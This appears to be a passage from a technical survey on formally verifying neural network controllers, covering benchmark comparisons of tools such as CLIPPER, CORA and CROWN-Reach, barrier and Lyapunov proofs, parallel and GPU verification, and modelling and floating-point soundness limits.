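CLIPPER can also split a state in the middle of the horizon. Suppose it cuts the heading at step 15. One case contains the trajectories whose heading is below the cut at that step, and the other contains the rest. CLIPPER then restarts a quick concrete run from each smaller set, which narrows the ranges of the neurons and plant functions at later steps. If the cut doesn't fall on a grid line, the two cases overlap slightly, which is sound but repeats some work.

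CLIPPER can also split neurons, but it never did so in its main tests, where most of the error that mattered to the bound came from the plant. Its rule scores each possible split by how strongly the bound depends on the quantity to be split, and splitting a state always scored higher.

### CLIPPER against CORA

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP, converted from continuous to discrete time. CLIPPER solved 10, and CORA, which uses zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, came second with 8. Four of the 12 properties are false, and for those a tool counted as successful if it computed the reachable sets. Of the eight properties that hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. The table gives the times for these eight in seconds, with a dash where a tool found no proof.

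| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| TORA | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | – | – | unsupported |
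| Navigation, robust | 4 | 30 | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – | unsupported |

CORA gave the smallest final set on six of the 12 problems and CLIPPER on two. CLIPPER was slower on Unicycle and the two navigation problems, probably because it restarts from boxes and reports its results as boxes. In all three problems, the vehicle turns as it moves, so the reachable set rotates, and CLIPPER had to split more often to make up for the wrapping error.

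CORA had more trouble with problem size. It failed on attitude control and on an airplane model with twelve state variables. CLIPPER completed both, although the airplane property is false. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures to how its computation grows with the number of state variables and the size of the network. The number of variables doesn't determine the outcome by itself, since no tool verified the docking problem, which has only four.

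The tools differ in how they bound the controller as well as in the set shapes they use, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of set shape. Akinwande and colleagues ran the rival tools themselves, taking most settings from each tool's competition scripts, and had to modify CROWN-Reach for discrete time. On the cruise control problem, they used a lower zonotope setting for CORA because the competition's setting made it crash. The ranking may differ in continuous time, where a tool must also bound the states between steps.

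### Tighter relaxations and later splits

CLIPPER's single planes are loose by design. For Unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues compared them with relaxations that break v cos θ into simpler operations, bound each one and combine the results. After 15 steps, the combined relaxations gave a set with 3.3 times less volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. Because the set has four dimensions, that reduction makes its average side about a quarter shorter. Neither version split any states, so the test doesn't show whether spending the extra 76 seconds on splits would have shrunk the set more.

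A second test compared splitting intermediate states with splitting only the starting set, using 96 cases each time. Intermediate splits reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 on Unicycle and 1.7 on attitude control, but took 25% and 15% longer. The average side of that set was only about 8% shorter on both benchmarks, a far smaller gain than in the one-variable plant. Symbolic bounds may explain part of the difference, because they already keep much of the information that interval arithmetic loses between steps.

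### Joining forward and backward analysis

A verifier can also shorten the forward run by working backwards from the end. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* divides the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, it computes every state that could enter that set within B steps. The system is safe if no forward set overlaps the unsafe set and the last forward set contains none of those states.

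Suppose the one-variable plant must be below 0.6 at step five. Linear bounds with slope 0 still allow any state in [−1, 1] after four steps, so another forward step with these bounds cannot prove safety. A single exact backward step shows that only states of 1.2 or more can lead to 0.6 or more, and these are outside the range, so the plant is safe. An exact forward step would also prove this. But a stable system spreads out when it runs backwards, so each backward step moves the dangerous states further from the target.

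To verify a reach-avoid property with backward sets, the verifier needs an outer bound that contains every possible predecessor of the unsafe set, and an inner bound that contains only states from which every trajectory is certain to reach the goal. FABRIC finds candidates for the inner bound by sampling and then proves each one with a forward run.

Backward steps usually take more computation than forward ones. The previous state could be almost anywhere in the operating region, so the first relaxation has to cover all of it. FABRIC computes a box of possible predecessors, uses that box as the new region and repeats until the volume stops shrinking. For attitude control, this made the predecessor set about 200 times smaller. The inner sets are still difficult to compute in higher dimensions. The best method took 9 to 14 seconds for TORA, which has four state variables, but about an hour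 and a half for attitude control, which has six.

The paper compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone, using three controller sizes for each plant. On Unicycle, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast, counting both the reach and the avoid parts. On TORA it took about eight times as long, roughly 17 to 26 seconds instead of two or three, and on attitude control about twice as long. Backward analysis seems to save time only when the forward run is slow and the backward steps are comparatively easy. The Unicycle result also depends on dividing the horizon into 47 forward steps and three backward ones, and FABRIC does not yet choose this division automatically.

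### Proving one step for a whole region

A Lyapunov proof avoids the horizon altogether, because it only has to show that V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a single step from every state in a region that the system doesn't leave. For safety, the verifier can use a barrier function B instead. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x') ≥ 0

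A system that starts where B is non-negative can then never leave that set, so it never reaches an unsafe state. B doesn't have to rise or fall at every step.

Even a loose bound can establish a barrier. An example is B(x) = 1 − x² for the one-variable plant, where every state from 1.2 upwards is unsafe. Linear bounds with slope 0 show that states in [−1, 1] stay in [−1, 1], which is all the third condition requires. These bounds prove safety for an unlimited number of steps, even though they are 32 times too wide after five steps.

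A Lyapunov proof requires more, because V has to fall. With V(x) = x², interval arithmetic can prove this on a positive cell [a, b] only if b is less than 1.5a. Twelve cells cover the range from 0.01 to 1 if each is about 1.47 times as far from zero as the one before, and another twelve cover the negative side. With these 24 cells, interval arithmetic proves that V falls by at least 6% per step; the true figure is 75%. Within 0.01 of zero, it shows that the next state is at most 0.015 away from zero. The system therefore ends up within 0.015 of its target and stays there. By contrast, running the same interval arithmetic forwards gave a width of 15.2 after five steps.

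### Barrier functions in continuous time

In continuous time there is no next state, so the barrier condition uses the rate at which B changes. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, some permitted action u must satisfy

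∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ 0,

where ∇B is the gradient of B and α is a positive constant. At the edge of the set B is zero, so the last term vanishes and the condition prevents B from falling any further. Inside the set, B may fall, but only at a limited rate.

This version proves that a safe action exists, not that a particular neural network controller chooses it. Engineers can use such a function in a safety filter, which corrects unsafe actions while the system runs. To verify a given controller π, the verifier must replace u with π(x) and bound the two networks together.

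If B is a neural network, the condition also requires bounds on its gradient, which standard linear bound propagation doesn't supply. The gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer. Vertovec and colleagues bound each matrix by linear functions and then bound the products one layer at a time. They combine the result with linear bounds on the plant and check the condition on a mesh of simplices, splitting any simplex where the bounds are too loose. The method handles larger networks than verifiers that work with the exact nonlinear formula, and it can process many simplices at once on a GPU.

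### Covering the state space

A one-step proof avoids the long horizon but has to cover a large region of states. A forward run for Unicycle starts from a box measuring 0.05 by 0.05 in position and 0.01 by 0.01 in heading and speed, and adds 50 more boxes if it uses one per step. Covering the region between the start and the goal with boxes of the starting size would take about 750 million. A verifier can use much larger cells wherever the proof has a wide margin, but the number of cells still tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

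Even with complete clipping, α,β-CROWN took 22 hours to prove a quadrotor with six state variables stable. CLIPPER verified attitude control, also with six state variables, over 30 steps in 3.5 seconds. The plants and properties differ, so the ratio of these times doesn't measure the relative speed of the two approaches. CLIPPER's forward proof also applies only to the chosen starting set and three seconds of operation, while the quadrotor proof covers every state in its region for an unlimited time.

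The two kinds of proof can be combined. A forward run can follow the system from its starting set into a small region around the target, and a Lyapunov proof for that region can cover everything afterwards. The forward run then needs only enough steps to reach the region, and the Lyapunov proof doesn't have to cover the rest of the state space. The last forward set must fit inside the region where the Lyapunov proof holds, so loose forward bounds mean that the proof has to cover a larger region, which makes it harder.

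## What more processor cores and GPUs buy

Splitting produces cases that a verifier can bound independently on different processor cores. If the work divided perfectly, p cores would finish p times as fast as one. This gain is modest when the running time grows exponentially. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the running time, 1,024 cores can handle only ten more neurons than one core in the same time, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

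The gain in tightness is also small when many state variables are uncertain at the start. In the same time, 1,024 cores can bound 1,024 times as many cells. With n uncertain variables, each cell is then 1,024^(1/n) times narrower. The error falls by the following factors:

| Uncertain variables | Error proportional to cell width | Error proportional to width squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
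| 4 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

### Why real speedups are smaller

Some cores sit idle if the cases are not equally hard. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, give the example of a problem that can be split on either of two neurons, with the resulting cases taking 310 seconds in total either way. One split gives cases of 10 and 300 seconds, so two cores need 300 seconds, while the other gives cases of 150 and 160 seconds, so two cores need only 160.

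Splitting a problem can also add work. Wu and colleagues observed that one or both halves of a problem often take about as long to solve as the whole. If both do, a second core saves no time. A verifier that cuts the starting set into 1,024 cells just to keep 1,024 cores busy may separately bound many cells that it could have proved safe together in one pass.

Other steps can't be shared at all, such as loading the network and computing the first bounds. If they take up a share s of the running time on one core, the speedup from p cores is at most

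1/(s + (1 − s)/p).

Under Amdahl's law, the share of the computation that must run serially limits the speedup from more cores. With 1,024 cores, a serial share of 1% limits the speedup to a factor of 91, and a share of 5% limits it to a factor of 20.

Exact bound tightening has a similar limit because it has to process the layers in order. Sosnin and Tsay's deep controllers have ten neurons per layer, so at most 20 solvers can run at a time, one for each neuron's upper bound and one for its lower bound.

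Memory is another limit, since each case needs its own neuron bounds. Coordinating the cores also takes time, which may be why Fast BATLLNN ran slightly slower on 24 cores than on four.

### Split-and-conquer

It is hard to predict which cases will take longest, so Wu and colleagues divide the problem further only where solving proves slow. Their method, split-and-conquer, uses a shared queue:

1. The verifier cuts the problem into as many cases as there are cores and gives each case a time limit.
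2. Each free core takes the next case from the queue and runs an exact solver on it.
3. If the solver runs out of time, the verifier cuts the case into four and adds the pieces to the queue, with a time limit 1.5 times as long.
4. The run ends when a core finds a violation or when the cores have proved every case.

Short time limits at the start identify the hard cases quickly, and longer limits later give the solver more time to finish a case before splitting it again.

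When a solver call times out, its work is lost. If the property holds, fewer than a quarter of the calls can time out, because each timeout creates four new calls. But the share of time lost can be much higher. If a call times out after 30 seconds and the four new calls take one second each, 30 of the 34 seconds are lost.

Wu and colleagues built the method into the verifier Marabou and compared eight cores with one, allowing an hour per problem. They tested the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, and two kinds of image network. One kind estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from 128 or 2,048 pixels, and the other classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Each entry gives the number of properties proved, followed by the number of violations found.

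| Networks | Problems | One core | Eight cores, input splits | Eight cores, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 101 + 40 | 130 + 45 | 125 + 45 |
| Taxiway images | 200 | 141 + 34 | 110 + 34 | 147 + 34 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 140 + 11 | 78 + 19 | 181 + 22 |

On ACAS Xu, eight cores with input splits solved 24% more problems than one core. The increase could be this small even if the cores divided the work perfectly, because difficulty varies enormously between problems and eight cores would add only those that take one core between one and eight hours to the set solved within the one-hour limit. The average time to find a violation fell from 431 to 109 seconds, although the eight-core runs also found five more violations.

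On the image networks, eight cores with input splits proved fewer properties than one core. Halving the range of one pixel out of hundreds makes hardly any neurons stable, so each piece is about as hard as the original problem. The cores therefore repeat nearly the same work, and lose it whenever they reach a time limit. Neuron splits avoid this problem, and eight cores using them did better than one on all three sets.

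The verifier gives priority to splitting neurons whose input range [l, u] is nearly symmetric about zero, because the two resulting cases are then more likely to be equally hard. It measures symmetry with (u + l)/(u − l), which is 0 for [−1, 1] and 0.98 for [−0.01, 1]. It chooses only from the first 5% of the unstable neurons, counted from the input, since early neurons affect more of the network.

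Before the main search, the verifier can also assume that a lopsided neuron is in its less likely state and spend two seconds trying to prove that this is impossible. If it succeeds, the neuron is stable and never needs splitting. The cores can test different neurons at the same time. This step slowed easy problems but helped on hard ones. Together with a rule for trying the more promising case first, it raised the number of solved problems from 559 to 574, out of 680.

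Switching verifiers on the same eight cores made a much larger difference on ACAS Xu. Neurify, which uses quick linear bounds and splits the input set readily, proved 133 properties in an average of 11 seconds each, while Marabou with input splits proved 130 in an average of 377 seconds. However, Neurify found fewer violations, and it proved fewer properties on the image networks than Marabou did with neuron splits.

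### Up to 1,000 cloud workers

Wu and colleagues also ran split-and-conquer on between 4 and 1,000 cloud workers. They tested it on five of the hardest ACAS Xu properties that four cores could prove in under two hours. With more workers, the verifier split each timed-out case into more pieces, from 4 pieces with 4 workers to 16 with 1,000.

The running time fell steadily up to more than a hundred workers, then levelled off when the problems took only a few minutes. The time limits may partly explain the levelling off. They started at five seconds and grew, so a case that led to five timeouts in a row had already taken 66 seconds, which extra workers can't shorten. Harder problems would probably keep more workers busy, but the experiment doesn't test this.

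### Newer versions of the solver

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that still offers split-and-conquer, but by default splits inputs only if the network has ten or fewer of them. It also has a portfolio mode, in which every core works on the whole problem with a different random seed. This avoids having to divide the problem evenly, but it helps only if the running time varies a lot between seeds.

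Better software also made the new version faster on the same hardware. Changing a data structure made a slow preprocessing step about 60 times faster. No longer rebuilding the equations after every split cut the running time of the solver's linear programming engine by more than half.

Choosing better splits can reduce running time as much as adding cores. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second neural network to choose which neuron to split. It roughly halved both the number of cases and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule. Doubling the number of cores would, at best, also halve the running time. The second network was trained on small networks and easy properties, but it also worked well on larger networks and harder properties.

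### Batches on a GPU

A GPU performs the same operation on many numbers at once. Linear bound propagation suits it well because it consists mostly of matrix products, so a verifier can stack hundreds of cases and bound them in one pass. Linear programming solvers are much harder to run this way.

Xu and colleagues' verifier runs branch and bound on a batch of cases at once. The batch size was 400 for their smallest image classifier and 200 for a wider one and a deeper one. They compared it with an earlier verifier, BaBSR, which solves a linear program for each case on one processor core. Both verifiers used the same basic rule for choosing neurons. The table gives average times in seconds, with a limit of one hour per problem.

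| Version | Small network, easy | Small network, hard | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches, slopes not optimized | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimized slopes, no batches | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimized slopes and batches | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

The full method, which combines optimized slopes with batching on a GPU, was up to 44 times as fast as BaBSR. With unoptimized slopes, the GPU version was slightly slower than BaBSR on one core because its bounds were so loose. On the easy problems, optimizing the slopes made the verifier 5.6 times as fast as BaBSR, and batching then increased its speed by a further factor of 7.9.

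Even with optimized slopes, batches of up to 400 cases made the method only about two to eight times faster. A single case probably already uses part of the GPU, and a large batch takes longer to bound than a small one. The one-hour limit also reduces the measured gain on hard problems, because 13% of runs on the small network's hard problems timed out even with the full method.

Without a GPU, the new verifier ran faster on two, four and eight processor cores than on one, but the speedup was less than proportional to the number of cores. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the hardware and the software library for matrix operations. Eight cores were far slower than one core with a GPU, especially on the wide and deep networks. Even on a single core, the new verifier was significantly faster than BaBSR, so much of its advantage comes from the bounds themselves.

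The verifier could hold at most 12,000 unresolved cases in GPU memory. Beyond that, it had to use linear programs. These tests used a graphics card from 2017, and newer cards have more memory and can process larger batches.

### GPU tools for closed loops

Several closed-loop tools now also use GPUs. Kaulen and colleagues describe how CORA's neural network verifier splits inputs and neurons together and processes all its sets in batches on a GPU. The tool immrax can run entirely on a GPU. CROWN-Reach bounds the controller on a GPU but computes the plant's Taylor models on ordinary processor cores.

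*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) moved the Taylor models to the GPU too. This required a simpler set representation, because a GPU works best on fixed-size arrays, and an ordinary Taylor model can gain terms at every step. Their tool, DiffReach, keeps the linear terms and at most a few quadratic ones, and puts everything else into the error interval, which makes the bounds somewhat looser but faster to compute. For 72 state variables, the linear terms take about 5,300 numbers, while a full set of quadratic terms would take about 194,000 more.

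A GPU with spare capacity can process more cells in very little extra time. On one test problem, splitting the starting set into eight cells raised DiffReach's running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds and reduced the volume of the computed reachable set by a factor of 3.3. Optimizing the bounds by gradient descent instead reduced the volume by a factor of 5.1 but took 108 milliseconds. Spare capacity can also be used for larger plants. Going from one quadrotor with 12 state variables to six linked quadrotors with 72 raised the time only from 0.14 to 0.20 seconds.

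More splitting made less difference on a ten-joint robot arm. The table compares the range of positions the arm's tip could reach with the range from 100,000 simulated runs.

| Method | Horizontal width | Vertical width | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| DiffReach, no splits | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| DiffReach, 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

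Bounding 512 pieces took only about seven times as long as bounding one, but it reduced the excess width by factors of 1.4 and 2.2. This is roughly the reduction to expect, because the ten joint velocities were uncertain at the start, and dividing their ranges into an even grid of 512 cells would make each cell 1.9 times narrower along each velocity. The true excess may be smaller, since simulations can miss extreme positions.

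Splitting the starting set also only partly fixed errors that grow over time. In a test of a quadrotor controller over a long horizon, DiffReach's bounds became infinite in 42% of runs. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces along the vehicle's three angles reduced this to 24%. In a separate test over ten steps, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its looser interval bounds became infinite in up to 95% of runs. When Shen and Chou split immrax's starting sets into 64 pieces, its bounds were still very loose.

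### The quadrotor benchmark

The ARCH-COMP quadrotor has twelve state variables, which makes it one of the largest plants in the competition. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and must bring the vehicle to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06, and keep it there, within a five-second horizon. At the start, the three positions and three velocities can each lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and rotation rates are exactly zero, so only six variables need splitting at first.

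Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes, ran them in parallel and proved the property in 3,466 seconds. CORA proved it on the same server in 33 seconds, about 100 times faster, because it used polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets.

More cores alone would probably not have closed the gap between CROWN-Reach and CORA. The server has a 64-core processor and no listed GPU. If CROWN-Reach kept every core busy, each core handled 16 boxes at about 217 seconds per box. With one core per box, the run would then have taken about 217 seconds, still more than six times as long as CORA's. A GPU could have sped up the computation of the controller's bounds, but CROWN-Reach would still have computed the Taylor models on the processor cores.

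JuliaReach could not prove the property for the full starting set, but it succeeded in about ten seconds when each of the set's six ranges was 100 times narrower. Covering the full set would require 100⁶ (one trillion) boxes of that size. At ten seconds each, they would take about 300 years on 1,024 cores. Larger boxes might work in parts of the set, but even a millionfold reduction in the number of boxes would leave a million runs.

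CORA's advantage on the quadrotor may depend on the version of the problem. No tool, including CORA, verified the quadrotor in the discrete-time tests by Akinwande and colleagues. CORA's developers also tuned its settings for each benchmark.

Parallel splitting did better on the double pendulum, which has four state variables. For the less robust of its two controllers, CROWN-Reach proved the property in 67 seconds with 225 boxes, while CORA returned "unknown" after six seconds. JuliaReach also proved it with 72 boxes in 825 seconds, down from 40 minutes on the same hardware a year earlier. Its developers attribute the speedup to rewritten software for Taylor models.

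### When hardware can replace a better method

Adding hardware works well when the verifier is already close to a proof. Suppose one core can bound about a million cases (2²⁰) in an hour. If the proof needs that many cases and they divide evenly among 1,024 cores, the verifier finishes in under four seconds, and there is little reason to look for a better bound.

But if the proof needs 2⁴⁰ cases, one core would take about 120 years, and 1,024 cores would take 43 days. A relaxation that halved the shortfall of the first bound would reduce the number of cases to about its square root, 2²⁰. Even if each case took ten times as long, one core would finish in ten hours.

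Before renting a large server, engineers can run a few rounds of splitting on one machine and count the cases that remain unresolved after each round. If the number soon stops growing, more cores or a GPU will shorten the rest of the run. If it doubles every round, each doubling of the hardware allows only one more round in the same time, and a tighter relaxation, a better set representation or a retrained controller is likely to help more.

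## What can be verified in safety-critical systems today

Verification tools can prove short-term safety for small controllers on simplified plants, usually in less than a minute. These proofs cover a mathematical model, so their value in a real car or aircraft also depends on how closely the model matches the physics, the sensors and the deployed code, and tighter bounds don't improve that match.

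### Results of ARCH-COMP 2026

Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on one 64-core server. The benchmarks contain 23 cases, counting each controller and each set of starting conditions separately. At least one tool gave a definite answer for the full starting set in 21 of these cases, with 14 proofs and seven violations. The fastest tool took less than a minute for 12 of the 14 proofs. These times exclude the work of choosing settings.

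The table gives proof times in seconds for ten of the benchmarks. "Violation" means the tool found a trajectory that breaks the property, and a dash means no reported result. CORA and CROWN-Reach also verified both controllers of the navigation robot. The remaining benchmark is VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
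|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violation |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
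| Double pendulum, more robust | 4 | violation | violation | violation | – |
| Airplane | 12 | violation | violation | violation | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| CartPole | 4 | 227, smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |

The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The properties cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds of operation.

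The 2026 results hardly differed from those of 2025. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, used the same hardware and the same 12 benchmarks, which date back at least to 2024. They tested the four current tools and NNV, which did not take part in 2026. The main difference in 2026 was that JuliaReach ran faster. Its time on the TORA ReLU controller also fell, from 232 to 66 seconds, but the speedup did not let it solve any new problems.

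### Docking and CartPole

In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear requirement, the only one of its kind in the competition. The small safety margin is probably another reason. At the nearest corner of the starting set, where the distance is 99, the speed limit is 0.403 and the starting speed can be as high as 0.396, so the bounds can grow by only about 2% before the proof fails there. JuliaReach proved the same requirement in about seven seconds when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198, well below the limit.

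CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, is difficult because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which is 500 control steps compared with 50 for the quadrotor. The organizers suggest that frequent control steps make the bounds looser. The requirement is also strict because the cart's position and the pole's angle can each start up to 0.1 from zero, and both must end within 0.001 of it.

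CORA verified CartPole only after its developers cut the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original width, which left 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the full set would take 81 boxes of that size. Verifying them one after another would take about five hours if each took as long as the one CORA verified, but boxes further from the target may be harder.

### When the controller acts

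The tool immrax models the controller as updating its action continuously, while the other tools hold each action fixed until the next control step, as the benchmarks specify. This difference can reverse the result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the single pendulum enters its safe range within half a second and stays there for the next half-second. With continuous updates, immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum enters the range too late.

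Both results can be correct because they describe different closed loops. A proof for one update rate does not apply if the controller is installed at another. For attitude control, immrax's result is unclear because a table in the competition report lists the property as falsified, while the text describes it as verified.

### What a verdict on VerticalCAS means

VerticalCAS advises a pilot once per second whether to climb, descend or do neither. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes as input the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft lose their horizontal separation. It then scores all nine advisories, and the system gives the one with the highest score. CROWN-Reach bounds these scores and checks that the same advisory has the highest score for every state in the current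 set.

In the benchmark, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The altitude difference must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. When the system advises the pilot to climb or stop descending, the pilot can accelerate upwards at 1/4, 7/24 or 1/3 of the acceleration of gravity.

The full requirement covers every sequence of pilot responses, up to 59,049 with three choices in each of ten seconds. The tools tested one fixed rule for choosing responses at a time. CORA and CROWN-Reach tested both the response that brings the aircraft closest together and the middle response, while JuliaReach tested only the middle one.

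A short calculation explains the results. Suppose the pilot starts 129 feet above the other aircraft and the system immediately advises a climb. With a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second and the weakest response, the altitude difference falls to 110.5 feet after one second, 100.1 after two and 97.7 after three, which violates the requirement. With the middle response it never falls below 102.8 feet. The same calculation agrees with all eight verdicts:

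| Initial descent (ft/s) | Smallest difference, weakest response | Verdict | Smallest difference, middle response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 106 ft | verified | 109 ft | verified |
| 22.5 | 98 ft | violated | 103 ft | verified |
| 25.5 | 89 ft | violated | 95 ft | violated |
| 28.5 | 79 ft | violated | 86 ft | violated |

Some violations would occur with any network. At 28.5 feet per second, even the strongest response lets the altitude difference fall below 98 feet within two seconds, wherever the pilot starts in the permitted range, so no network could meet the requirement.

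The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, and the requirement covers only the first ten. A violation is therefore not a near-collision, and a proof stops 15 seconds before the most dangerous moment. Proofs that assume a fixed pilot response also don't cover a pilot who responds weakly in one second and strongly in the next, which could change the later advisories.

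### Errors in the plant model and the sensors

A bound can be exact for the model and still wrong for the real system. In the one-variable plant x' = x + u with u = −0.5x, the next state is at most 0.5 if x starts in [−1, 1]. If wind can add as much as 0.1 at each step, the true maximum is 0.6. A verifier can include the wind as an extra variable, but someone has to measure how large its effect can be.

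The competition's plants leave out most such effects. Only Unicycle has an explicit disturbance, which changes its acceleration by at most 0.0001. The single pendulum has no friction, and the airplane model doesn't calculate aerodynamic forces separately. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing tools, but a proof about one of these models doesn't certify a real aircraft.

Converting a plant to discrete time can add another error. The competition's discrete versions use Euler's method, which holds the rate of change fixed during each step. If a state decays at a rate equal to its own value, one Euler step of 0.2 seconds takes it from 1 to 0.8. The true value is 0.819, so a tight bound on the discrete model would exclude it.

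Sensor errors affect the plant through the controller, which chooses its action from the measured state. If the sensor in the one-variable plant can be wrong by up to 0.2, the next state can again reach 0.6. The verifier can represent this by adding a variable for each sensor's error. For a quadrotor with 12 measured states, that means up to 12 more variables at every step, which makes it harder to keep the bounds tight.

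Cameras are a bigger problem because no exact formula gives the image for each position of a vehicle. The verifier needs a model of the camera and its surroundings, including the lighting and weather. It can then prove safety for every image that the model can produce, but real images may differ. Cai, Fan and Bak found in their emergency braking study that verification is hard even with such a model.

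### Rounding in the deployed code

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a valid bound on the exact network can fail for the deployed one. For example, the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

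An attacker can exploit differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the deployed network's. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, so a neuron that computes it can switch on a hidden part of the network in only one of the two environments. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of operations, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the change. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed network would still round.

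In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed adversarial images for networks that a verifier had declared robust. They also showed that someone who can change a network's weights or structure can make CROWN give wrong results.

These attacks are a serious concern when a controller comes from an untrusted supplier. In an ordinary controller, the rounding error is usually tiny. Adding 64 numbers in single precision gives an error of at most about four millionths of the sum of their absolute values. The attacks can make this error matter by using enormous weights. If the weights are moderate, an engineer can bound the total rounding error and add it to the model as a small disturbance.

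Even tiny errors can matter when the margin is close to zero. Rounding could change the advisory in VerticalCAS if two scores are almost equal, and it could invalidate a Lyapunov proof near the target state.

Quantized networks, which restrict numbers to a limited set of values, can avoid part of the problem. With fixed-point arithmetic, adding integers in a different order gives the same result as long as no number gets too large for the hardware. Szász and colleagues point out that developers can also bound the rounding error, making it possible to verify the deployed network.

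The verifier has to analyze the quantized network, because a proof for the original may not carry over. Suppose the controller u = −0.5x brings every state closer to zero, but quantization limits its output to multiples of 0.1. When x is 0.08, the exact action is −0.04, which rounds to zero, so the state stays at 0.08 forever.

### VerSAILLE and unlimited time

The cruise control benchmark covers only five seconds of driving, but a car must stay safe for the whole trip. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that removes the time limit. It starts with a control envelope, a rule for which actions are allowed in each state. Researchers prove once that any controller that follows the rule is safe forever. The verifier then only has to prove that the network follows it.

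Take a simplified version of their cruise control example, in which a car approaches another one that travels at constant speed. Let p be the gap in metres and v the speed at which it closes, in metres per second. If the car behind can brake at 5 m/s², it needs v²/10 metres to stop closing in. A state is therefore safe if

p > v²/10.

The controller chooses an acceleration a once per second. As long as the car is still closing in after that second, the action is permitted if the new state is safe too:

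p − v − a/2 > (v + a)²/10.

With a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the controller may not coast, because coasting would leave 30 metres when the car needs 40. Full braking leaves 32.5 metres, and the car then needs only 22.5. Setting a = −5 reduces the second inequality to p > v²/10, which holds in every safe state. Full braking is therefore always permitted from a safe state, so the controller never runs out of permitted actions, however long the trip lasts.

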